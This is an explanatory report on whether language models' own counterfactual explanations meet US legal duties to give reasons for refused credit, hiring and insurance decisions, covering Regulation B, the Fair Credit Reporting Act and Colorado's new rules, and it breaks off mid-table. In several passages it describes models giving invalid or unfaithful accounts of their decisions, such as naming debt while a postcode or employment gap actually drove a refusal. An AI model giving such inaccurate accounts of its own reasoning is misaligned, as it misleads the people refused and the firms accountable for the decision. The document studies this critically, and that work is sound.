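# Can an AI model's own counterfactuals satisfy the legal duty to explain credit, hiring and insurance decisions?

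## What the duties ask for and what a counterfactual offers

When a lender refuses a loan, an employer rejects an applicant or an insurer raises a premium, the law often requires the firm to tell the person, and in many cases to give reasons. Such a refusal or worsening of terms is called an adverse action, and the letter that US law then requires is an adverse-action notice. In credit, the notice must either state the principal reasons, meaning the factors that actually weighed most, or tell the person of the right to obtain them.

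Firms have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in these decisions. Anyone with access to such a model can ask it what would have changed the outcome and get a fluent answer, such as "Had your debt payments been $1,100 a month instead of $1,200, you would have passed." This reads like both a reason and advice, but the model can generate it whether or not it is true.

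*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), written with the EU's data protection law in mind, distinguishes three things a refused person may be owed: the reasons for the decision, grounds for contesting it, and a way to get a different result. Legal duties cover the three unevenly. A federal rule, quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), requires US lenders to give reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". That wording covers what the lender did but not what the applicant could do next. European law adds a right to contest the result of some automated decisions.

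Wachter and colleagues proposed that counterfactual explanations could serve all three purposes. A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if certain facts about the person had been different. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it if she earned £45,000. The general form is that the system returned result *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other values and nothing else had changed.

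Such a statement describes how the outcome depends on facts about the person, so nobody has to explain the inside of a model with millions of interacting variables. But it describes only the system, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. She would indeed trust him less if he were not one, but that doesn't show whether he deserves trust. A true counterfactual can therefore reveal that a decision was made for a bad reason.

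### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = income in thousands of dollars + 4 × years in the current job − monthly debt payments in dollars ÷ 50

A score of 30 passes. The applicant earns $48,000, has been in her job for one year and pays $1,200 a month on her debts. Her score is 48 + 4 − 24 = 28, so the lender refuses her. Any of three changes would have closed the gap of two points:

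| What would have been different | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt payments of $1,100 a month | 48 + 4 − 22 | 30 |
| Income of $50,000 | 50 + 4 − 24 | 30 |
| 1.5 years in the job | 48 + 6 − 24 | 30 |

All three counterfactuals are true, and so are mixtures, such as an income of $49,000 with debt payments of $1,150. Each change takes her exactly to the decision boundary, the line between the cases a system accepts and those it refuses.

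The table is already of some use to her. If she actually pays $1,100 a month and the lender's file is out of date, she now knows that the error decided her case and has grounds to contest the refusal.

A counterfactual is valid if the decision changes when someone submits the altered case afresh. A counterfactual with debt payments of $1,150 would be invalid here, since it leaves her at 29. Arithmetic is enough to check validity for a formula, but checking it for a language model requires running the model again. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) do this in a new context window, a session containing none of the earlier exchange, because the original answer could bias the new one.

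A valid counterfactual is minimal if it changes the case no more than needed to change the result. Lowering her debt payments to $600 would give her a score of 40, so that counterfactual is valid. But the cut is six times larger than necessary, and an applicant who believed she had to make it might give up. Defining minimality requires a measure of distance between cases. If *x* is the original case, *f* the system and *d* the measure, the minimal counterfactual is the case *x′* with the smallest *d*(*x*, *x′*) among the cases where *f*(*x′*) is the other result.

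The choice of *d* affects which counterfactual counts as nearest. In percentage terms, the smallest change in the table is to income (up 4%), followed by debt payments (down 8%) and time in the job (up 50%). If *d* measured trouble to the applicant instead, waiting six months could well be the smallest change. Partly for this reason, Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single nearest one, and that the choice should take account of whether the person can change the fact in question at all.

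A counterfactual does not always offer recourse, which is something a refused person can do to be accepted. If the formula also took off points for a bankruptcy eight years ago, "without the bankruptcy you would have passed" might be valid and minimal, but the applicant could not act on it because she cannot undo the bankruptcy.

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the model's output, and a valid counterfactual can fail this test. Suppose a language model reads the application in place of the formula and marks the applicant down heavily for her postcode. Lower debt payments might still have changed the decision in her favour. The sentence about $1,100 would then hold however many times the model was rerun, but it would leave out the postcode, the factor she would most have wanted to know about.

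Even when the formula is known, the three counterfactuals do not show which reason was the principal one, because each closes the same two-point gap. Debt took 24 points off her score, more than any other factor, which suggests that debt was the principal reason. But an applicant with ten years in the job would have had 36 more points than she did, which suggests that it was her short tenure. The answer depends on whom the lender compares her with, which a counterfactual does not specify.

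A counterfactual in a refusal letter can be true of the system that made the decision without giving the reason the law requires, so its truth and its legal adequacy have to be checked separately.

### Who decides and who explains

Both answers depend on the part the language model played. Three arrangements need separate treatment:

- (a) A language model decides and explains itself.
- (b) A conventional scoring model decides, and a language model writes the explanation.
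- (c) A language model recommends, and a person decides.

A counterfactual is self-generated only if the model that made the decision or recommendation also writes the counterfactual, without any outside search or test. When the model makes the decision, as in (a), there is no formula to consult, so the deployer (the lender, employer or insurer that uses the system to decide about people) can check whether the counterfactual is valid only by running the altered case. It has reason to check, because when Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change that would flip their predictions, most of the changes the models gave were too small to do so.

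When a scoring model makes the decision, as in (b), the language model is describing a different system, so its account is not strictly self-explanation. The deployer is in a much better position here, because a program can search the scoring model and compute the counterfactuals exactly, as in the table above. The language model then only has to put the results into words. VIPS's *AI for Credit Scoring Explainability*, a teaching page, describes a similar setup, in which the language model receives SHAP values (numbers that divide a score among its contributing factors) and turns them into plain language. The page warns of explanations that sound plausible but are wrong. A lender can catch many of those by comparing the letter with the figures. If the language model receives only the application and the refusal, its explanation is a guess about another system's behaviour, and I would not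 expect the scoring model's soundness to protect against errors in that guess.

The score may also be only part of the decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with a credit score of 700 or more, rejects everyone below 600 and looks further into those in between. Lenders may also add fixed rules and human judgement. Suppose the lender in the earlier example also refused anyone with less than two years in a job. Debt payments of $1,100 would still lift the applicant's score to 30, but the lender would turn her down, so a counterfactual that is true of the scoring model would be false of the decision.

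Where a person makes the decision using a model's recommendation, as in (c), the model's counterfactual is about the recommendation, while the reasons for the refusal are the person's. A loan officer may have refused for a reason that does not appear in the model's output. But an officer who accepts every recommendation contributes nothing to the result, so the arrangement is effectively (a). An organisation chart will not show which is happening, though records of how often officers overrule the model might.

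### How far firms use each arrangement

The available surveys mostly count all kinds of AI together, so they give only an indirect picture of language model use and don't show whether lenders use language models to decide on loans. The broadest survey in lending, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 54% of firms reported using AI for credit risk and underwriting. That figure includes pilots, and nearly all uses apart from software development and fraud detection were still mainly in pilot or development. A summary of the same survey, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues' *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), reports that 71% of firms use generative AI somewhere in the business and 63% build internal workflows on outside companies' models. The deployer is therefore often a different firm from the developer,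 the company that builds or supplies the system.

The more detailed evidence suggests that lenders mainly use conventional models. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of tests on their data, and they reported human oversight of high-risk decisions. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it. In the US, FinRegLab likewise describes underwriting built around scoring models.

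Lenders seem to be adding newer tools to the steps around the score. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. In business lending, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported in October that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A memo that AI drafts and a banker then reads is close to arrangement (c). It is unclear how many lenders have a language model write the adverse-action notice itself, as in (b).

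Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) suggests faster adoption. It asked 230 US banking professionals where a lack of human control over AI agents posed the greatest risk, and 63% named lending or collections. Only 13% answered that they had no deployment yet. Wolters Kluwer infers that the vast majority of institutions are deploying or planning such agents in high-stakes work. The question is weak support for that inference, because respondents could name a risk even if their bank used no agents.

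Estimates of employers' AI use in hiring vary widely with who runs the survey and who answers it. SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. Polls of hiring managers give much higher figures. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 poll for the résumé company Resume Genius in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, though only 35% named screening or ranking applications. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) summarises another poll, in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them.

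The 65% and 35% figures are hard to reconcile, and the SHRM figure makes the 65% look doubtful. Some respondents may also be counting simple keyword filters as AI. Still, automatic rejection at the screening stage is the most likely place to find arrangement (a) today, if the screening tool is a language model.

Insurers look more cautious. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers and found nearly two-thirds using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal tools made up 64% of the reported uses. These include assistants for underwriters, which fit arrangement (c). DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* counts 84 uses that involve agents, out of 957 reported, and these are mainly in early development. Insurers expect agents to spread further into claims, fraud detection and underwriting over the next three to five years.

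## The reasons a US lender must give

The three counterfactuals in the worked example do not show whether income, debt or time in the job was the principal reason the lender refused the applicant. Under US credit law, the lender identifies that reason by comparing her with other applicants, and it can differ from the reason a true counterfactual suggests.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Congress added the right to reasons in 1976, expecting that lenders who had to explain refusals would find it harder to discriminate, and that applicants would learn where they fell short and could correct a lender's mistakes. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, where section 1002.9 covers notices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, also publishes an official commentary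 on it. The commentary's section on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, contains most of the answers relevant to language models.

### From the application to the notice

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested, closes an account or worsens its terms, or turns down a request for a higher limit. If the lender offers different terms and the applicant accepts them, the lender has not taken adverse action.

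An informal exchange can trigger the duty. Under the CFPB commentary, someone who only asks whether she could get a mortgage has made an application if the lender evaluates her information, decides it would not approve her and tells her so. The commentary's example is a lender that tells a consumer it would refuse her because of a bankruptcy. The same answer from a lender's chatbot would presumably trigger the duty too, because the test is what the lender decides and communicates.

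Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, the application is complete and the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her and tells her only that she has a right to the reasons, she has 60 days to request them and the lender has another 30 days to reply, so the explanation may reach her months after the decision. If the lender used a language model to decide and waited until then to prompt it for reasons, the model might be a newer version, so it would be safer to record the reasons at the time of the decision.

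Business borrowers have similar rights, but a lender need not give reasons to a company with annual revenue above $1 million unless the company asks for them in writing. The lender must notify such a company within a "reasonable time", and under the commentary 30 days is always reasonable.

The commentary lets a lender refuse an application as incomplete if the lender lacks enough information to decide. But a lender that has enough information and refuses on the merits may not give missing information as the reason. Suppose an applicant's file has no recent payslip, and a model recommends refusal because of high debts. The statement "With a payslip, you would have been approved" might be true if the payslip showed a large raise, but the reason for the refusal would still be the debts.

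Appendix C of Regulation B contains sample forms that lenders may copy. Form C-1 has a checklist of principal reasons that includes "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". According to a reprint by CustomsMobile, proper use of Forms C-1 to C-4 satisfies the requirement to notify the applicant and state reasons. The Federal Reserve's *Appendix C to Part 202*, printed in 2008, already contains forms with the same numbers and purposes. Because the forms are much older than language models, a modern model may well use factors that the checklist lacks.

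Under Appendix C, a lender may not tick the closest reason on the list if it used a different factor. It must add the real factor to the form or tick "other" and explain. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

### What counts as a reason

The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The rule on scores also excludes counterfactuals about the score itself, such as "With two more points you would have passed." This is true of the applicant in the example, and no smaller change in her score would have been enough, but it does not meet the duty.

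The reasons must also be accurate, meaning that they describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

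However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" when the problem was that she had moved recently. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A language model's list of eight things to improve may be useful advice, but the lender would still have to work out which were the principal reasons.

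A lawful notice can therefore be much less informative than a counterfactual. A lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough, whereas "Had you been in your job for 1.5 years, you would have passed" also gives the applicant a target. The law permits this extra detail but does not require it.

Some systems automatically refuse applicants because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy or being a minor. The lender must then disclose that specific fact. In the earlier variation, the lender also refuses everyone with less than two years in a job. If that rule caused the refusal, the notice must name length of employment, regardless of the applicant's score or what would have improved it.

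### Calculating the principal reason

For ordinary scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and selects the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average can come from applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or from all applicants. A lender may use another method if it produces results substantially similar to either.

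Suppose that applicants who just pass have an average income of $46,000, three years in the job and monthly debt payments of $1,400. The formula gives them 46 + 12 − 28 = 30 points. The comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 48 | 46 | +2 |
| Time in the job | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Debt payments | −24 | −28 | +4 |
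| Total | 28 | 30 | −2 |

She did better than the typical successful applicant on income and debt, and 8 points worse on time in the job. Length of employment is therefore the principal reason, and the only one to list.

The counterfactual "Pay $100 less a month and you would have passed" is still true, but it concerns debt, on which she scored 4 points better than the people who passed. If the lender relied on it to give "excessive obligations" as its reason, it would contradict its own scores.

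Comparing her with all applicants can change the result. Suppose they average $55,000 in income, two years in the job and $1,250 in debt payments, for a score of 55 + 8 − 25 = 38. She is 7 points below average on income, 4 below on time in the job and 1 above on debt, so income becomes the main reason, followed by length of employment. Two lenders with identical formulas and applicants could therefore lawfully give different principal reasons. This is somewhat arbitrary, but neither method would select debt.

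The methods compare an applicant with other applicants, whereas a counterfactual for one factor depends on how far the applicant is from passing and how many points the factor is worth. Another applicant also earns $48,000, but he has been in his job for six years and pays $2,200 a month on his debts. His score is 48 + 24 − 44 = 28, the same as hers, and he too would pass with $2,000 more income, six more months in the job or $100 less in monthly payments. Compared with applicants who just pass, though, he is 2 points better on income, 12 better on time in the job and 16 worse on debt. The lender therefore owes the two applicants different reasons, even though it could give them the same advice.

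Choosing the smallest change does not fix this and can make it worse. The percentage change needed in a factor is the gap divided by the points that factor currently contributes, ignoring the sign. Her short time in the job contributes few points, so it was the principal reason and also needs the largest percentage change. A system set to find the smallest percentage change would suggest income first and put time in the job, the legally correct reason, last.

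A lender could state the reason and add the counterfactual separately as advice: "Principal reason: length of employment. Lower debt payments could also have changed the result." That seems consistent with the rule if the letter clearly distinguishes the two. Since the lender might be liable for a false statement, it would still need to check the advice.

### Whether a language model is a scoring system

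These calculations need a score for each factor. A language model that reads an application and answers "approve" or "refuse" doesn't supply those scores, so it is not obvious which part of the commentary applies to it.

Regulation B, as reprinted by Lexaris, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and aspects of the transaction. The Federal Reserve's parallel version has the same definition (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). A language model that decides without human involvement is arguably mechanical, but it may respond to the wording of a cover letter as well as to income and debts, and nobody has fixed in advance which attributes count.

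A scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" only if it rests on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The lender must also have developed it to evaluate creditworthiness, validated it with accepted statistical methods and revalidated it periodically. Every other way of evaluating applicants is a judgmental system, so an automated system that doesn't meet these conditions can still be lawful, but it counts as judgmental. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a guide for compliance staff, accordingly recognises only two types of system under the decision-making rules.

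A general-purpose language model instructed to assess loan applications would almost certainly fail that test, because its developer did not derive it by comparing good and bad borrowers. A lender that trained a model on its own repayment records and validated the results might pass. The category was designed mainly to control the use of age. A statistically sound system may score age within limits, but in a judgmental system the lender may use it only to evaluate a relevant element of creditworthiness. That restriction matters for a language model that reads a whole application, including the date of birth.

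The classification is less helpful for deciding what reasons to give. The CFPB commentary on judgmental systems requires reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If a language model decides, there is no such person. If the model is treated as the reviewer, almost any factor would qualify, because the lender gives it the entire file and it has, in a sense, reviewed everything.

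Classifying the model as judgmental relieves the lender of the rules for selecting reasons from a score, but the general requirements apply to both judgmental and scoring systems. The reasons must still be the principal ones and accurately describe what the lender considered, so the lender cannot choose a factor from the file because it is plausible. A model's own counterfactual is the right kind of evidence only if someone has shown that the factor it names affected the decision.

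There is a way to carry the scoring method over to a language model. The lender could replace one fact at a time with its average among applicants who just pass, and run the application again. For the formula, this reproduces the earlier table exactly:

| Fact replaced | New score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income becomes $46,000 | 26 | −2 |
| Time in the job becomes 3 years | 36 | +8 |
| Debt payments become $1,400 | 24 | −4 |

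Only changing the applicant's time in her job turns the refusal into an acceptance. These changes are also counterfactuals, but they use other applicants' values rather than values from the decision boundary, so the results show where she fell short of those applicants.

The match is exact because the formula adds its factors. A language model might ignore a short time in the job when income is high, or treat two moderate weaknesses as worse than one serious one. The effect of replacing a fact would then depend on the rest of the application, and changing facts one at a time could miss a combination that mattered. If the model gives no numerical score, the lender has no obvious way to find the applicants who "just pass" and would need a substitute, such as the share of repeated runs in which the model approves them. The commentary does not endorse any such substitute for language models.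 It allows other methods, but a lender would have difficulty showing that results are "substantially similar" to those of a calculation it cannot perform on its model.

The commentary is clearer when a scoring model makes the decision and a language model only writes the letter. The lender must choose the reasons from the factors in the scoring model. The language model can put "length of employment" into a full sentence, but if it changes the reason to "unstable career", it describes a factor the lender may never have scored.

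Many lenders combine a score with human judgement. If the lender refuses an application at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the application passes that stage and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score also used those factors. If the lender in the earlier example refuses an applicant after looking further into a score between 600 and 700, the reasons must come from both components. The CFPB's commentary on section 1002.6 adds that the scoring component can still qualify as statistically sound when the lender also uses a judgmental stage.

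The commentary does not address a loan officer who follows a language model's recommendation, and it is harder to say which rule applies to her. The rule about the person making the decision fits well if she reads the application herself, but if she reads only a memo from the model, she has reviewed only what the memo contains. If a postcode determined the recommendation but the memo mentions only the applicant's debts, the officer could sincerely give debt as her reason, and the notice would still omit what determined the outcome. There is a good argument that, under the rule for combined systems, the recommendation is a component the applicant failed, so the lender must disclose its actual basis too.

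### The separate disclosure for credit scores

A refused applicant may receive a second list of factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports. A lender that bases its refusal even partly on a credit report must tell the applicant so. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries.

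The CFPB commentary states that disclosing these key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement to give the reasons for a refusal. Neither does disclosing that the lender obtained a credit report. If the lender refused someone because the report showed overdue debts, it must give the overdue debts as the reason.

The two lists can differ because they may describe two models. Suppose the lender in the example also bought a credit score and used it as a minor check. The applicant's recent card applications might have lowered her score, although the lender refused the loan because of her short time in the job. The notice would have to list recent enquiries as a factor in the credit score and length of employment as the reason for the decision. The counterfactual "with fewer card applications you would have had a higher credit score" could be true even if the higher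 score would not have got her the loan. A language model drafting the letter from a file with both lists could easily merge them, so the lender should label them before giving the file to the model.

The applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the record came in a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report. The applicant then knows where to dispute an error. A counterfactual about her rent payments would not by itself identify that company.

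### Withdrawn guidance and the surviving rule

The CFPB addressed opaque models in two circulars, documents that explain how the agency interprets the law. Circular 2022-03 concerned lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to tell why they refused an applicant. The CFPB concluded that these lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own methods was no defence.

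In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that a lender could not rely on the checklist in the sample forms if none of the listed reasons accurately described the reasons for its decision. In one example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. The CFPB thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even though the lender might see the profession as a sign of future income. It also expected a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of her spending to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

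The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. That day it also withdrew a 2022 opinion on how the law protects existing borrowers when a lender revokes their credit or worsens the terms.

Lenders must still give reasons even though the CFPB withdrew the circulars, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars set out the agency's interpretation but created no obligations, and the CFPB can change the regulation only through a formal rulemaking. Regulation B still has no exception for complex models, and its commentary still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons. A lender that can't identify those reasons can't comply, so the main conclusion of Circular 2022-03 still holds.

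Much of the guidance in Circular 2023-03 also still applies, because Appendix C independently forbids ticking the closest available reason. The circular's demand for detail has weaker support. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" with no further explanation, and a lender could argue that "purchasing history" is just as specific. One could reply that the model scored purchases at particular kinds of shop, for example, rather than purchasing history in general. That reply is persuasive if the lender knows what the model used, but the CFPB statement supporting it is no longer in force.

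The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the amendments appear not to have changed the notice rules. The changes it proposed in November 2025 concerned policies that unintentionally disadvantage protected groups, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, not the duty to give reasons. The CFPB commentary still contains all the requirements described here, and the CustomsMobile reprint, last checked for updates in August 2026, still ties the sample forms to section 1002.9.

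### Bank regulators in November 2026

Federal bank regulators have recently discussed AI in lending more generally but have added little on how to select reasons. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026) on November 12 and a speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026) on November 16.

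Two days later, PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A proxy stands in for a characteristic the lender may not use. For instance, time in a job could be shorter for people who have recently returned from raising children. In the worked example, an accurate notice would name length of employment, which would give the applicant some reason to ask whether that factor was fair. She would have no such reason if she were told only the counterfactual about debt payments, even though it is true.

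In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, wanted banks to decide for themselves how best to use new technologies. Her position is compatible with the duty to give reasons, because that duty leaves the choice of model to the lender.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it as support for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence" in ordinary business. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term comes from a recent executive order and covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". The law firm lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers.

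The framework creates no new standards for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should adjust their scrutiny to the importance of each use. Banks may classify risks by the possible consequences, how much agency they give the system and how much people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. Under that approach, a simple language model that refuses loans on its own could deserve more attention than an advanced one that helps an officer find documents.

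Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework does not address the risk of models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil objected that the framework leaves out that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for AI risks. He also found it inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits and controls that banks set. Newsroom America reports that the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category.

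The OCC presents the framework as a supplement to existing compliance work, and national banks owe reasons under Regulation B whether or not the framework mentions them. The criticism about unclear refusals is fair if examiners nonetheless treat the framework as a complete list of what to check. Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Most consumers already have a right to the explanation, but the audits would be a larger change because Regulation B does not require a lender to have an outsider test whether its stated reasons are the ones its model used.

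## US duties in hiring and insurance, and Colorado's rules

Federal law requires lenders to tell a refused borrower the principal reasons, but it entitles a rejected job applicant or insurance customer to much less. Their main protection is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which deals with where a firm got its information rather than why it made its decision. The Act applies when an employer or insurer relies on a consumer report from an outside company, such as a background check or credit report. If an employer's own language model rejects someone after reading only her application, the Act doesn't require the employer to give her notice.

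### Notices about consumer reports

An employer that uses a consumer report to reject an applicant must contact her twice. Before rejecting her, it must give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights, so that she can point out mistakes. After rejecting her, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell her she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute errors. It must also tell her that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The employer could give those reasons, but the Act generally does not require it to.

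These duties do not require an explanation, so a counterfactual cannot satisfy them, but it could undermine them. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant after a background check wrongly attributes a stranger's conviction to her. The employer also tells her that, according to its model, three more years of experience would have got her an interview. Even if this is true, it draws her attention to her experience and away from the background check error, which she could have disputed immediately.

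Insurers do not have to send the advance notice, but they must send the later one if a report leads them to refuse cover or charge more. The US Supreme Court adopted a counterfactual test for what counts as "more" in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), which compares the price charged with the price the customer would have paid if the insurer had not considered her credit.

Suppose an insurer quotes a new customer $1,150. If the same calculation with a neutral credit score gives $1,000, her credit raised the price and the insurer must notify her. If the neutral score also gives $1,150, the insurer doesn't have to notify her, even if excellent credit would have lowered the price to $950. The statement "With excellent credit you would have paid $950" is true in both cases, so it does not show whether the insurer owes her a notice. An insurer that sets prices with a language model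 would have to decide what "neutral" means and run the case again. Deleting the credit report might produce a different price than replacing it with an average one.

The Act may cover more hiring software than employers have assumed. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores candidates on how well they match a job. They argue that the scores are consumer reports. The legal definition of a consumer report is broad, and includes information about someone's character or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies for employment purposes. It is less clear whether a software vendor is such an agency. A vendor that collects information about candidates from elsewhere and sells an evaluation of them closely resembles one, but a vendor that only processes an employer's own files can more plausibly argue that it supplies a tool.

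If the applicants' theory is right, candidates could see their reports before a rejection and dispute the contents. They would still have no federal right to learn why the employer turned them down.

### State rules for insurers

Some states require insurers to give reasons. Under section 791.10 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer that makes an adverse underwriting decision, such as refusing cover, must either give the person the specific reasons in writing or tell her that she can request them, much as lenders must under Regulation B.

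New York's insurance regulator set a more demanding standard in a July 2024 circular letter on AI in underwriting and pricing. The letter interprets existing law rather than creating new law. The regulator expects an insurer to give details of all the information it based an adverse decision on, including the source. The insurer cannot excuse a vague explanation by pointing to a vendor's proprietary algorithm. A self-generated counterfactual would rarely meet this standard. For example, "With a newer roof, you would have been insured" would be incomplete if the insurer had also relied on past claims and aerial photographs.

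### Colorado's Act and the rules under it

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require reasons for a much wider range of automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The law covers lending, employment, insurance, housing, education, health care and essential public services. It replaces a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect.

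Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a deployer to send a person a disclosure within 30 days after an adverse decision. The disclosure must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain her rights and tell her how to get more information. On request, she can learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

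The Act's list of required disclosures does not mention principal reasons. The requirement to disclose them appears in the August draft of the rules that the legislature told the attorney general to write, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. A company could argue that the attorney general has gone beyond the Act, although the Act requires him to clarify what the disclosures contain, and it would be hard to describe a system's role in a refusal without explaining why the system counted against the person.

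The Department filed that draft on 11 August and revised it on 6 October. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Department had adopted the rules. The adopted version expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, which the August definition of financial services did not mention, and specifies when a company can decline a request for human review. The October revision changed the numbering, so the August rule numbers are no longer reliable. The requirements below come from the August draft unless a later change is noted.

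### When a model has influenced a decision

The Act applies only if a system's output "materially influenced" the decision. The output must have been more than a minimal factor and must have affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. When a model recommends and a person decides, the second condition raises another counterfactual question about whether the person would have decided differently without the model.

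This is hard to prove afterwards, so the draft rules use a presumption. In August the attorney general's office proposed two versions of the test and asked for comments on which to adopt, if either (Byte Back, 2026). According to the law firm Seyfarth, both versions presumed influence under similar conditions. Typically, the system gives a person a score, and the decision-maker reviews it before reaching a result consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

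The October draft kept the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the system would trigger the presumption, so a more accurate system would trigger it more often.

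That is a real drawback, but a deployer can rebut the presumption. As Crenshaw acknowledges, the October draft accepts evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. An employer could therefore have recruiters record their own view before they see the score. If those records show that a recruiter had already decided to reject someone, the model's counterfactual is irrelevant to the reasons for the rejection, because it explains only a recommendation that made no difference.

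### Testing a counterfactual against the disclosure rules

Suppose a Denver employer uses a language model to score applications for a team-leader job from 0 to 100, and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. One applicant scores 61. The employer asks the model what would have changed the result and gets the reply, "With two more years of management experience, you would have got an interview." The reply is true, but her score was low mainly because the model treated a four-year gap in her employment as a sign that she would soon leave.

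| Required by the August draft | What the model's answer provides |
| --- | --- |
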